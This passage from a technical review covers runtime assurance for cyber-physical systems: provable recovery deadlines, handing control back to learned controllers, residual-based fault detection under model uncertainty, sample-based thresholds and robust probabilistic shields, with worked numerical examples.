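A proof that the fallback keeps the plant safe does not necessarily show how soon the danger ends. In *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, Nigam and Talcott (2023) have a machine prove that the danger ends within a fixed number of control cycles. In one of their scenarios, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at up to 10 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. They define risk levels by the distance left beyond the stopping distance. "Safer" requires at least three seconds' travel at the current speed, "safe" requires at least two, and anything below one is "bad". The fallback takes over at "safe" and has to restore "safer" without passing through "bad".

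With cycles of 0.1 seconds, the tool proved recovery within five cycles and found a counterexample for four. A hand calculation shows why. At 10 metres per second, the car enters the worst part of the "safe" level with 20 metres to spare beyond its stopping distance. Under full braking, this spare distance stays the same while the speed falls, and it equals three seconds' travel once the speed reaches 6.67 metres per second. Braking to that speed takes 0.42 seconds, so no fallback with these brakes could meet a deadline of four cycles.

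The tool also exposed a flaw in the first definition of "safer". A car creeping forward half a metre from the crossing could not reach that level in time, so Nigam and Talcott added a rule that very low speeds count as "safer". With that rule, the five-cycle proof succeeded when the sensor misjudged the pedestrian's distance by up to 12.5 per cent, but failed at 33 per cent. When one car followed another, the deadline depended on how hard the leader might brake. A cautious fallback recovered in two cycles when the leader's braking was set at 2 metres per second squared, but at 5 metres per second squared it failed even with four cycles. At that higher rate, only a fallback that always made an emergency stop recovered in two cycles.

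These proofs cover a finite stretch of time, but the result holds for a journey of any length. Each journey alternates between normal periods and recoveries, and Nigam and Talcott prove by induction that checking one recovery is enough. The monitor must also run often enough that the car can't skip past the "safe" level, or dip into "bad", between two checks.

The deadline assumes working brakes. If they deliver 30 per cent of their strength, the car in the hand calculation takes about 3.3 seconds to return to "safer", though it still stops before the crossing. A missed recovery deadline is therefore itself evidence of a fault, and the system can detect the miss with a simple timer.

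In *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) instead derive a recovery time from a rate of convergence. They certify a tube around a trusted path. After switching to the recovery behaviour anywhere inside the tube, the car's distance to the path shrinks at least as fast as e^(−γt), so it falls to a tenth within 2.3/γ seconds. They extend this result to disturbances and model error. Only the recovery behaviour needs an accurate model, so the other controller can drive where models are poor. On a full-size autonomous racing car in the rain, the method repeatedly brought the car back from an aggressive line at the limit of its grip.

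### Giving control back

The simplest rule after a takeover is never to return control. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) use this rule in the basic design of *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*. At each step, the untrusted controller must supply a sequence of commands that provably leads back to a safe region. If it fails to, the system plays out the last approved sequence and then runs the backup forever. They tested this on a one-tenth-scale racing car that had to pass a marker at more than 2 metres per second. When the human driver proposed a move that might have been too slow, the stored commands took the car past the marker fast enough. Abate and colleagues add that the system could reactivate the untrusted controller once the car is back in the safe region, because the monitor would catch any further bad proposal.

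Permanently disabling the learned policy after an alarm therefore adds no safety as long as the model is right, and it can lose much of the policy's benefit. In a fast loop, a detector with the usual threshold of three standard deviations would typically disable a working policy within seconds, at its first false alarm.

An action check can also replace a policy that was about to recover by itself. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that this happens because such filters often test whether the backup manoeuvre is feasible, not whether the policy would stay safe if it continued. Suppose the fallback for the unstable plant can push with at most 3, so its recoverable region ends at 14.5. A policy that goes to 16 and pushes back with 5 would be inside the region again one step later, but the check takes over before it can return.

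*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reduces such interventions during operation. After a takeover, the system analyses the state that the rejected command would have produced. If it can prove the fallback safe from there, it adds that state to the recoverable region and doesn't intervene the next time. Otherwise it searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region.

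If the system waits for a residual alarm to stop before returning control, it could wait forever after the fault has gone. Suppose a fault of 0.5 lasts a single step and the disturbance then stays at 0.1. The residual falls towards 0.167 but never below it, so the alarm could continue indefinitely. Resetting the observer's estimate to the latest reading removes the old error at once, at least when the sensor is exact.

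Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020), in *It's Time to Play Safe*, build shields that are guaranteed to return control to a black-box system within a set time. The shield can observe the system's outputs but not its internal state, which the error may have changed. So it runs several fault models side by side, discards each one that the outputs contradict, and returns control when all the remaining models agree on the state. Sometimes no such shield exists. For example, if a fault changes a clock that the system never resets, the shield and the system can't synchronize again. The guarantee also assumes a single, temporary error from a list that the designer wrote beforehand.

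*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile robot that switches between several fallback controllers to shorten recovery, then returns control to the learned policy. The decision took at most 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the control period, and the robot stayed safe when the researchers injected faults.

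A weakened motor stays weak after the state recovers, so the action check needs a new model of the plant before the policy gets control back.

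## Fault detection when the plant model is approximate or learned

A new model for a weakened motor would have to come from recent measurements, so it would be approximate, as the original model was. The scalar detector has so far used the plant's exact factor of 0.9, which no engineer would know. Suppose the true factor is 0.95 and the observer still uses 0.9.

### What a wrong coefficient does to the residual

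Subtracting the observer's update from the plant's still removes the command u, but part of the state now remains:

e(k+1) = 0.4 e(k) + 0.05 x(k) + w(k) + f(k)

The term 0.05 x(k) acts like an extra disturbance whose size depends on the state the policy drives the plant to. If the policy holds the state at 3, the term is 0.15, and the residual of a healthy plant settles at 0.15/0.6 = 0.25 even when w is zero. This is above the old threshold of 0.167, so the false alarm would continue for as long as the state stayed at 3.

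If the state stays within 1, the mismatch and the disturbance together reach at most 0.15. The threshold then has to be 0.25, and only constant faults above 0.30 are certain to trigger the alarm. If the state can reach 10, the threshold rises to 1.0 and the fault size to 1.2. In general, if the state can reach X, only constant faults above 0.2 + 0.1X are certain to trigger the alarm, so the detector becomes less sensitive as the policy's range grows. An action check that confines the state to 1 instead of 10 makes the detector four times as sensitive, but it also excludes most of the states in which the policy may have learned to operate.

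With several variables, the extra term is (A* − A)x + (B* − B)u, where A* and B* are the true matrices. If B is wrong, the command doesn't cancel out of the residual either, so two policies on the same machine no longer produce the same residual. An actuator that is 2 per cent stronger than its model adds 0.1 to the residual at a command of 5, as much as the largest disturbance.

A threshold that follows the state recovers some of the lost sensitivity. With an exact sensor, the rule

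t(k+1) = 0.4 t(k) + 0.05 |y(k)| + 0.1

bounds the healthy residual at every step if it does so at the first. The threshold settles at 0.167 when the state rests at zero and rises to 1.0 when the state stays at 10. A small fault can hide while the policy is far from zero, but the detector has a chance to catch it once the policy returns.

No threshold lets the detector distinguish a fault from permitted model mismatch if both have the same effect. For example, the detector must not raise an alarm when wear changes the factor from 0.9 to 0.95, because a healthy machine might behave the same way.

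### Bounds from known ranges and recorded steps

The engineer needs the figure 0.05 before setting any of these thresholds. A detector that has raised no alarm cannot provide it in advance, because it bounds the mismatch only for past steps. A data sheet or an experiment usually gives a range for the true factor, such as 0.85 to 0.95. An engineer who knew that the factor was 0.95 would correct the model instead.

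*Adaptive Set Observers Design for Nonlinear Continuous-Time Systems* (2010) starts from such ranges and treats faults as additional, "fictive" parameters that are zero in a healthy plant and move well away from zero when something breaks. For example, a weakened actuator becomes a parameter that multiplies the command. The method can distinguish an uncertain mass from a failing motor only if the designer knows beforehand how a failing motor affects the equations.

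A set-valued observer returns a set, rather than a single estimate, that is certain to contain the state. Suppose this set runs from 0.95 to 1.05, the command is zero, and the factor is between 0.85 and 0.95. With a disturbance of up to 0.1, the next state lies between 0.71 and 1.10. If the sensor can be off by 0.05, a healthy reading lies between 0.66 and 1.15. A reading of 0.9 narrows the set to between 0.85 and 0.95. A reading of 1.3 fits no healthy plant in the family, so there must be a fault if the ranges are right.

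*Simultaneous Input and State Set-Valued H∞-Observers For Linear Parameter-Varying Systems* (Khajenejad and Yong, 2020) designs such an observer for plants whose matrices change with operating conditions. The observer also returns a set of possible values for an unknown input, with no assumptions about that input. If the set excludes zero, something is acting on the plant that the model doesn't include. The method requires every linear model in the family to be strongly detectable, meaning that no unknown input can make the state grow while the measurements stay at zero. The earlier two-state plant with the growing hidden fault fails this condition.

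Recorded steps can narrow the range of possible model parameters. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Optimal Input Design* (2026) uses the set of all linear models consistent with a recording and a bound on the noise. Suppose that, with a command of zero and a disturbance of at most 0.1, one healthy step took the scalar plant from 1 to 0.93. The factor multiplying the state then lies between 0.83 and 1.03. If another such step took the state from 10 to 9.4, the factor lies between 0.93 and 0.95. The second step is more informative because the disturbance is small compared with the state, which is why it helps to choose the experiment's inputs.

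For matrices, the set is a zonotope, which is a centre plus bounded multiples of fixed matrices. The basic construction lets the error in each recorded step vary freely. The paper adopts a refinement from earlier work to discard combinations of errors that no single linear model could explain.

If the observer now uses 0.94, with a gain that still shrinks the error to 0.4 of its size, the threshold for states up to 10 falls from 1.0 to 0.333, and the smallest constant fault certain to trigger the alarm falls from 1.2 to 0.4. This improvement assumes that the plant is linear, that the disturbance stayed within 0.1 during the recording, and that nothing was broken at the time. Data can refute these assumptions but can't prove them, however many steps agree. For example, a further step from 5 to 5.2 would require a factor of at least 1.02, which is outside the earlier range, so at least one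 assumption would have to be false.

### Trusting a learned model near its data

A neural network that imitates the plant has no coefficient with a physical range. Its error at a recorded step is easy to measure, but the engineer needs a bound between the recorded steps. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, obtain one from a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the error can change from one point to another. If the error is 0.05 at a recorded point, the limit on its slope is 0.2, and the new point is 0.5 away, then the error at the new point is at most

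0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.15.

The bound for a whole region uses the largest measured error and the largest distance from any point in the region to the nearest data. In the one-dimensional example, a largest error of 0.1161, a slope of 0.1919 and a distance of 0.3633 give a bound of 0.186.

The distance is the easiest of these numbers to check, because a program that stores the recorded points can compute it at every step and report when the policy has taken the plant too far from them. But keeping the distance small can require a lot of data. If each variable runs from −1 to 1, two points are enough to put every state of a one-variable plant within 0.5 of the data. The helicopter has six state variables and two commands, so a regular grid that achieves the same distance needs 6⁸ points, about 1.7 million.

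The measured error is reliable only if the plant is deterministic, as Knuth and colleagues assume. With a disturbance of up to 0.1, a measured error of 0.05 could mean a true model error of 0.15.

The slope is the hardest to justify. Knuth and colleagues compute the slope of the error between many pairs of points and keep the largest slope from each batch. They fit a distribution with a finite upper endpoint to these maxima, then use the estimated endpoint plus a margin. The result exceeds the true largest slope with a chosen probability, but only in the limit of infinitely many pairs per batch. Disturbances can make the estimate far too large. For example, if a disturbance makes the next states of two points 0.01 apart differ by 0.2, the computed slope is 20 instead of 0.2.

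An engineer could instead bound the slopes of the plant and the network separately and add the bounds. Tools exist that bound a network's slope from its weights, although the tightest one didn't scale to the networks that Knuth and colleagues used. The sum, however, ignores any cancellation between the two slopes. If the plant's slope is 0.95 and the network's is 0.9, the sum is 1.85, while the slope of their difference is 0.05.

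Knuth and colleagues use the bound to restrict the controller. Their planner allows only paths that stay near the data and leave enough margin that the model's error can't push the system out of the trusted region in one step. In tests with a robot arm and a quadrotor, the system could stray from its planned path and become unsafe when the planner used the same learned models but ignored the bound. The same restriction benefits a detector by keeping the policy in the region where the threshold is valid.

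### An action check with an approximate model

An action check also needs a bound on the model error. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) bases its check on a barrier certificate, a function h of the state that is negative at every unsafe state and, under the fallback controller, never falls from positive to negative. For each command the policy proposes, the decision module predicts h one control period ahead from its current value and rates of change. It then subtracts the largest possible error of this approximation and switches to the fallback if the result isn't positive. It also switches if the state could leave its operating range within the period, because the error bound holds only inside that range.

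Their proof assumes exact dynamics. If the model's value for the state's rate of change can be wrong by up to ε, and h changes by at most G per unit of state, the prediction over a period η can be off by a further Gεη. The module must also subtract this amount, and the proof of the fallback needs a similar margin. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2025) extends the method to approximate models with an error bound, and reports that the system stayed safe when an attacker manipulated the neural controller's inputs.

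Both papers use a microgrid as the test case, a small power network that can run separately from the main grid. A neural controller must keep a solar inverter's voltage within 3 per cent of 0.48 kilovolts. In the 2022 experiments, Damare and colleagues derived the check from a simplified model and ran it in a detailed simulator. To test the timing of the switch, they used a controller that kept raising the voltage. The check switched at 0.4921 kilovolts on average, about three control periods of 3.2 milliseconds before the voltage would have passed the limit of 0.4944.

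That leaves 0.0023 kilovolts for errors in the model. Over 100 simulated runs in the same configuration, the two models' voltages differed by at most 0.0004 kilovolts. In the most complex configuration, the difference reached 0.0014 kilovolts, which would be more than half of such a margin. All these runs used the fallback controller, so they don't show how far the models diverge under the neural controller. The largest difference in 100 runs is also not an upper bound, and the detailed simulator is itself only an approximation of a microgrid.

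### Residuals straight from recorded signals

Another approach computes the residual directly from recordings, without a model. It usually relies on Willems' fundamental lemma, which is summarized in *Willems' Fundamental Lemma with Large Noisy Fragmented Dataset* (Kiani, 2026). Under the lemma, if the input of a linear plant varies enough during a recording, pieces of that one recording can be combined to form any short stretch of behaviour that the plant can produce.

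Three numbers describe one step of the scalar plant with a factor of 0.95 and no disturbance: the measurement, the command and the next measurement. If the recording contains (1, 0, 0.95) and (0, 1, 1), every healthy step is a linear combination of these two triples. Twice the first plus three times the second gives (2, 3, 4.9), so a healthy plant that measures 2 and receives a command of 3 must measure 4.9 next. If it measures 4.4 instead, the new triple lies 0.29 from the plane that the two recorded triples span, and this distance is the residual. *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals and their application* (2026) develops this projection for longer stretches of data.

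The requirement that the input vary enough is hard to meet with recordings of a trained policy. If the policy always applies u = −0.8y, every recorded step is a multiple of (1, −0.8, 0.15), and the recording spans a line instead of a plane. After retraining, a new policy would produce healthy steps off that line, and the detector would raise a false alarm. The engineer therefore has to deliberately vary the commands during the recording.

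Noise causes the opposite problem, because three noisy triples almost never lie in one plane and so together span the whole space. Every possible step is then a combination of recorded ones, so the residual is always zero and the detector can't detect anything. The lemma assumes noise-free data, but Kiani proposes a way to use it with large, noisy datasets. *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals and their application* notes that detection methods based on the lemma either ignore uncertainty or treat it as noise to be estimated.

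Autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, have a similar weakness. Their reconstruction error serves as the residual. In *Control theoretically explainable application of autoencoder methods to fault detection*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2022) train them on fault-free recordings of commands and measurements. They warn that an overfitted network learns disturbances as part of the plant's dynamics, which makes faults harder to detect. In the extreme case, the network copies its input, so the residual is zero whether or not the machine has a fault.

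Engineers can also use recordings to build detectors that tell faults apart. *A Data-driven Approach to Actuator and Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Estimation* (2016) describes a filter that uses past commands and measurements from all but one actuator or sensor, so that its residual reacts to every fault except those in the omitted part. In *A data-driven approach to UIO-based fault diagnosis*, Fattore and Valcher (2024) build an unknown input observer, which ignores disturbances of any size. They look for constant matrices that can be used to calculate each recorded next state from the command, the state, the measurement and the next measurement. If one set of matrices fits every step, the formula accounts for the unmeasured disturbance. One of the matrices must also make estimation errors vanish after a finite number of steps.

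Two tests on the recording check whether such an observer exists. One stacks the recorded states on top of the next measurements and requires the rank of this matrix to equal the number of states, disturbances and faults combined. In their example, with five states, two disturbances and one actuator fault, the rank must be eight. They simulated 150 time steps, and the resulting observer's error vanished after three steps. From then on, it estimated an actuator fault exactly, with a delay of one step.

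The method requires measurements of the whole state during the recording, as does *Data-Driven Observers Design for Descriptor Systems*. For the helicopter, this would require extra sensors for the angles' rates of change, at least for the test flights. The data must also be free of unmodelled noise. In the example, the stacked matrix has eight rows, so a little random noise would give it rank eight even if no suitable observer existed. For noise during operation, Fattore and Valcher recommend the usual threshold, which again requires a bound, although the recording was meant to make one unnecessary.

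### Neural networks inside the observer

Engineers can also keep the known part of the model and use a neural network for the rest. In *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that the matrices A, B and C are known and treat everything else, such as air resistance and gusts, as one unknown disturbance. The network uses the residual to correct estimates of the state and the disturbance.

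The certificate is a matrix inequality similar to the one for the helicopter's ellipsoids, with extra terms that bound each neuron's output. Solving it directly works only for tiny networks. On a model of the X-29 aircraft, a standard solver took less than a second for 9 neurons, found the problem infeasible for 128 and failed for 576. Wang and colleagues therefore first train the network to reduce the error at sampled points, then adjust its weights until the inequality holds. For 576 neurons, this took 895 seconds, compared with 2,210 when they trained on the inequality from the start.

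In a simulated quadrotor landing, the observer reduced the tracking error from 2.20 to 0.15 metres. With a network trained in advance to predict the air cushion near the ground, the error was 0.57 metres. For an underwater vehicle crossing a trail of vortices, the error was 0.050 metres with the observer and 0.096 metres with a conventional disturbance observer.

The guarantee assumes a limit on how fast the unknown disturbance changes. Part of that disturbance depends on the state, so the limit depends on how abruptly the policy moves the plant. A motor that suddenly loses half its strength under a steady command breaks the limit because its effect jumps. The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the error reaches zero while the disturbance keeps changing. Near zero, the stabilizing terms shrink with the square of the error, but the disturbance term shrinks only in proportion to the error,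 so the certificate guarantees only that the error settles within a small region around zero.

None of these tests included a fault. The observer is designed to keep the residual small by attributing any discrepancy to the disturbance, so a weakened motor would appear mainly in the disturbance estimate. A detector would have to apply its threshold to that estimate.

Zhang, Suganda and colleagues (2026) divide the work differently in *Neural-ESO*, which they test on a real quadrotor. A network predicts the disturbance from the position, velocity and previous command, and a conventional observer estimates whatever the network misses. The network's output affects the drone's motion, which affects the network's input, so an overly sensitive network could destabilize the loop. They therefore limit the network's slope during training and prove that the errors stay bounded if this limit is small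 enough relative to the controller and observer gains. The proof also assumes limits on how fast the disturbance and the command change. They enforce the command's rate limit in software.

The table gives the average height errors in centimetres over five landings or five cycles of flight.

| Flight | Network only | Observer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing as in training | 2.49 | 1.84 | 0.37 |
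| Landing beside a slope | 3.74 | 0.66 | 1.53 |
| Fast flight near the ground | 5.47 | 1.91 | 4.09 |

The network helped in the conditions it was trained on and did harm in others. In the fast flight, a controller with neither component had an error of 4.08, so adding both did not help. A lower slope limit made the network less accurate in familiar conditions but safer in others. With a limit of 0.5 instead of 1.0, the error was 0.71 for the ordinary landing and 0.63 beside the slope.

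These flights also show how a fault detector could raise false alarms. If it raised an alarm whenever the observer corrected the network by a large amount, a healthy drone could trigger it just by flying in conditions that were not in the network's training data.

### When the observer learns the fault

After the fast flight, Zhang and colleagues retrained the network on 30 seconds of new data, and the error fell to 0.89 centimetres. The training target was the total disturbance, which is the network's prediction plus the observer's correction. If a motor had been weak during those 30 seconds, the network would have learned the weakness as part of the aerodynamics. *Cylindrical Battery Fault Detection under Extreme Fast Charging* (2021) periodically updates learned models of a battery's voltage and temperature as the battery ages. A slow fault already present in the update data could disappear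 from the residual in the same way.

For example, suppose the scalar plant's observer keeps an estimate b of the unexplained part of each step. At each step, it adds b to its prediction and adds 0.05 times the residual to b. If the state stays between −1 and 1, the mismatch and the disturbance together are at most 0.15, and the worst healthy residual is 0.453. This is larger than the fixed observer's 0.25 because a disturbance can first pull b in one direction and then reverse.

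When a constant fault of 0.6 begins, with no mismatch or disturbance, the adaptive observer's residual rises to 0.91 and the alarm sounds for eleven steps. The alarm then stops, although the fault is still there, because b is approaching 0.6. With the fixed observer, the residual would have stayed at 1.0. If the fault instead grows by 0.02 per step, the adaptive observer's residual levels off at 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the alarm still hasn't sounded after 1,000 steps, when the fault has reached 20.

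Putting the threshold on b fixes this. In a healthy plant, b never exceeds 0.15, so a larger value proves a fault, and a constant fault above 0.30 always pushes b past 0.15 eventually. The fixed observer had the same limit of 0.30. Adaptation therefore doesn't have to make the detector less sensitive, but it still requires a bound on the mismatch between the model and a healthy plant. Without the 0.15 bound, a learned value of 0.2 could come from either a poor model or a fault.

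A residual can also shrink without any online learning. In *Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation in Autonomous Nonlinear Systems* (2023), a neural observer trained in advance produced a large residual when a sensor failed abruptly. When a fault came on smoothly, the observer began to follow the false readings and the residual shrank again, so the method detected the fault but couldn't identify the sensor. *State Observers with Prescribed Output Error Bounds* (2026) resets the estimate whenever the residual reaches a set limit, so an alarm with a threshold above that limit could never sound. The paper suggests treating unusually frequent resets as a sign of a fault, but leaves the details to future work.

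In *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning*, Taheri, Han and colleagues (2026) use an observer that learns the fault itself, with one network for actuator faults and one for sensor faults. They train the networks on recorded faults and adjust only the last layers during operation. Whether the observer can tell two faults apart depends on the angle between the directions in which they move the measurements. If one fault moves two sensors by (1, 0) and another by (1, 0.1), the angle is 5.7 degrees, and a sensor error of 0.1 is enough to confuse them. If the angle is zero, no instantaneous linear test can separate the faults. The angles change as the machine moves, so two faults that are distinguishable at one moment may not be at the next.

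A simulation compared the new learning rule with ordinary gradient descent on a spacecraft with four reaction wheels, two of which dropped to 25 and 50 per cent of their strength. Both methods estimated the spacecraft's angles about equally well, but the new rule estimated the wheel faults more accurately. In a run that added faults in two of the three angle sensors, gradient descent gradually began to estimate a fault in the healthy sensor too. A small estimation error therefore doesn't prove that an adaptive observer has correctly identified the faulty part.

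The theorem states that the errors eventually enter a bounded region and stay there. It assumes that some fixed set of ideal last-layer weights represents the faults with bounded error, that the fault-free observer converges, and that all signals remain in a bounded set. The size of the region depends on the unknown ideal weights, so an engineer would need a bound on them to derive a threshold from the theorem. The assumption that all signals remain bounded again requires a proof for the closed loop.

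### What a verifier can prove about an approximate model

The threshold that follows the state fits easily into a contract. The true state x, the true factor a and the disturbance w are ghost variables:

```
/*@ requires \abs(a - 0.9) <= 0.05 && \abs(w) <= 0.1;
    requires y == x && \abs(x - xhat) <= t;
    ensures  \abs(x - xhat) <= t; */
{
  t    = 0.4*t + 0.05*fabs(y) + 0.1;
  xhat = 0.9*xhat + u + 0.5*(y - xhat);
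  //@ ghost x = a*x + u + w;
}
```

In exact arithmetic, the proof needs only the error equation and the triangle inequality. It covers every factor between 0.85 and 0.95, including one that changes at every step, and makes no assumption about the policy. The verifier has to accept only the first line of the contract.

The other methods divide in the same way:

| Method | What a contract could state | What the verifier would have to accept |
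|---|---|---|
| Models consistent with a recording | The program computes a set that contains every such model | The plant is linear, the noise bound held, and nothing was broken during the recording |
| Learned model near its data | The threshold matches the distance to the nearest recorded point | The slope of the model's error |
| Barrier-based action check | The program switches whenever the predicted h, minus its margins, isn't positive | The error bound on the dynamics |
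| Observer built from recordings | Its matrices fit every recorded step | The recording represents the plant, with no unmodelled noise |
| Neural observer with a matrix inequality | The error bound holds for the stored weights | A, B and C are correct, and the disturbance changes no faster than assumed |
| Observer that adapts | The learned term stays within a set limit | A healthy plant never needs a larger term |

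Some of these contracts would take considerable work. The neural observer's contract has to carry the inequality for each neuron through the code, and somebody has to establish the matrix inequality separately because the provers may fail on it when there are hundreds of neurons. An adaptive observer changes its weights during operation, so its contract has to cover every value they can reach. The simplest solution is for the program to clip the learned term, so that the limit holds by construction.

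Runtime checks can partly test some of the accepted assumptions. For example, a program can compare two nearby recorded steps and report if the error changes faster than the assumed slope allows. But the slope could still exceed the assumed value between recorded points, and no finite recording can rule that out for every state.

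## Guarantees drawn from samples

A finite recording can't rule out a bad value between its points, but it can show that one is improbable. The resulting guarantee covers most runs rather than every permitted signal, and it holds only if future runs are generated in the same way as the recorded ones. It doesn't require a hard bound on the disturbance, like the 0.1 used to set the threshold of 0.167.

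### A threshold from 99 flights

Suppose a helicopter makes 99 fault-free ten-minute flights under the same policy, and the largest residual from each flight is recorded. Conformal calibration sets the threshold at the 95th smallest of these 99 values. If the next flight is also fault-free, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent.

The proof assumes that the 100 flights are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new flight then has the same chance of taking any rank from 1 to 100, and its peak exceeds the threshold only if its rank is 96 or higher. Because the proof uses only ranks, it does not require a normal distribution or an accurate model, though a poor observer results in a high threshold.

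For n runs and a false alarm rate α, the threshold is the kth smallest peak, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*). With 998 runs and a rate of 0.1 per cent, k is 999, which is more than the number of peaks, so the threshold is infinite and the detector never raises an alarm. A rate of 0.1 per cent therefore requires at least 999 runs, and a rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999.

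Each sample has to be a whole flight, because consecutive residuals within a flight resemble each other and are not exchangeable. This has the advantage that the 5 per cent false-alarm limit covers all the readings of a flight together, whereas the usual three-standard-deviation rule gives a false alarm every few seconds in a fast loop. The limit doesn't cover a twenty-minute flight, which has more time than the sampled flights to reach a high peak.

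The 5 per cent false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 flights the engineer might have recorded. About one set in 40 gives a threshold whose actual false alarm rate is above 10 per cent. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a stricter guarantee, in which the rate is at most α with probability 1 − δ over the choice of recordings. Their formula is cautious and needs at least 600 runs if α and δ are both 5 per cent. An engineer can get the same guarantee from 59 healthy runs by setting the threshold at the largest peak. If 5 per cent of healthy runs exceed a given level, the chance that all 59 stay below it is 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5 per cent. More runs still help because they allow a threshold below the largest peak.

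Calibration on healthy flights doesn't limit the rate of missed faults. The growing fault in the earlier two-state plant leaves the residual near zero, so no useful threshold detects it. An engineer could also record 99 flights with a weakened motor and take the fifth smallest peak. A new flight with a motor weakened in the same way would have a 95 per cent probability of reaching that level. But the level may lie below the threshold from the healthy flights, and then no single threshold achieves both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. The result also doesn't carry over to other faults. The flights used as healthy examples must be free of faults, because five faulty flights with high peaks among those 99 are enough to put the threshold at a faulty flight's peak.

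### Intervals for unknown probabilities

A shield for a probabilistic model needs different numbers, such as the probability that wind pushes a drone into the next cell. The shields described earlier take these probabilities from a known model, but in practice somebody has to estimate them by counting how often each outcome occurs.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the accuracy of such an estimate. If n independent trials share the same unknown probability, the observed frequency is off by more than ε with a probability of at most 2e^(−2nε²). To keep that below δ, the engineer needs

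n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

trials. For an error of 0.01 and a δ of one in a million, this is about 72,500. Confidence is cheap, because a δ of 5 per cent would still take about 18,400 trials. Precision is expensive, because an error of 0.001 takes a hundred times as many trials as 0.01.

A model contains many such probabilities, and all the intervals have to be right at once. The standard solution is to divide δ among the intervals, since the chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances. With 1,000 unknown probabilities, an error of 0.01 and an overall δ of 5 per cent, each probability needs about 53,000 trials, compared with 18,400 if there were only one.

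Hoeffding's inequality gives loose bounds for rare events. Suppose 1,000 trials of an action produce no crash. At 95 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's interval for the crash probability extends to 0.043, while the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes from the exact binomial distribution, extends only to 0.0037. Neither interval can rule out a crash, however many trials succeed. An engineer can rule one out only by assuming a minimum probability for every transition that exists. If this minimum is 0.01 and the lower limits for the transitions already seen add up to more than 0.99, the remaining probability is too small for another transition.

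### A shield that works for every model in the set

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds a shield from such intervals. As in the earlier shields, the computation is a game, but the policy's opponent now picks the worst probabilities the intervals allow. For each state, a program computes the lowest risk the policy can achieve against this opponent.

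The shield also keeps a budget, the amount of risk it can still permit. This closes the trap described earlier, in which a shield without memory allows a 10 per cent risk at every step and the total reaches 34 per cent. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent for the whole run, and the interval for the crash probability of a risky action is 5 to 10 per cent. After a crash the budget counts as 1, and the shield requires the worst-case average of the next budget to stay within the current one. If v is the budget left when no crash occurs, then

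0.10 × 1 + 0.90 v ≤ 0.10

so v is zero and the policy can't take the risky action again. If more data narrow the interval to between 4 and 5 per cent, v can be 0.053. That pays for a second risky action, and the total risk is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent. More data have not made the machine any safer, but they allow the policy to do more.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits respects the limit for every model in the set. They also show that, under some conditions, the shield allows almost as much reward as the best policy that is safe for the whole set. If the set contains the true model with 95 per cent confidence, the safety result holds for the real system with the same confidence. The 10 per cent risk applies to each run separately, while the 5 per cent risk comes from the dataset, which the engineer draws only once. If that dataset produces a set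 that excludes the true model, every later run may be riskier than the limit.

The shield was tested in six simulated environments, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each pair of state and action. In one, Pacman collects coins and has to avoid a ghost in at least 95 per cent of episodes. The coins have up to 2²⁸ arrangements but don't affect safety, so the shield's model omits them and has 4,624 states.

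The experiments compared the robust shields with one that treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. That shield often earned high rewards, but it frequently missed the safety target with small and moderate samples. The robust shields met the target throughout, though with little data they were cautious and earned less. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the target. With more data, the robust shields' rewards approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities.

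Each evaluation covered 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. A policy that fails in 10 per cent of episodes would get through 15 without a failure about one time in five, so the safety claim rests mainly on the theorem. The amount of data is a bigger obstacle for a physical machine. Taking 20,000 samples of even one action per state in Pacman requires 92 million transitions, which is more than ten days of operation at 100 steps per second. The experimenter must also be able to start the system in any chosen state, which is easy in a simulator.

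In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) collect the data while the policy trains and rebuild the shield every 1,000 episodes. They assume that the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. In a simulation where an agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the policy trained without a shield ended 99 per cent of its episodes unsafely, compared with about 4 per cent for the default version of their method.

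That version replaces Hoeffding intervals with a faster estimator that has no finite-sample guarantee, because the guaranteed intervals sometimes stayed too wide to be useful. More caution didn't always make the policy safer. In an aircraft simulation, the agent first found an imperfect route and flew it often, so the intervals along it became narrow. The robust shield then kept the agent on this route and blocked less explored alternatives that may have been safer. To gather data elsewhere, the algorithm takes a random action in 5 per cent of steps, even if the shield forbids it, so there is no strict guarantee during training.

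### Evidence that accumulates

All these intervals describe the machine at the time of the recording. A monitor can test during operation whether that description is still accurate. A test that compares each new result with a 5 per cent limit will almost certainly raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. Sequential tests avoid this by using mathematics similar to that of betting.

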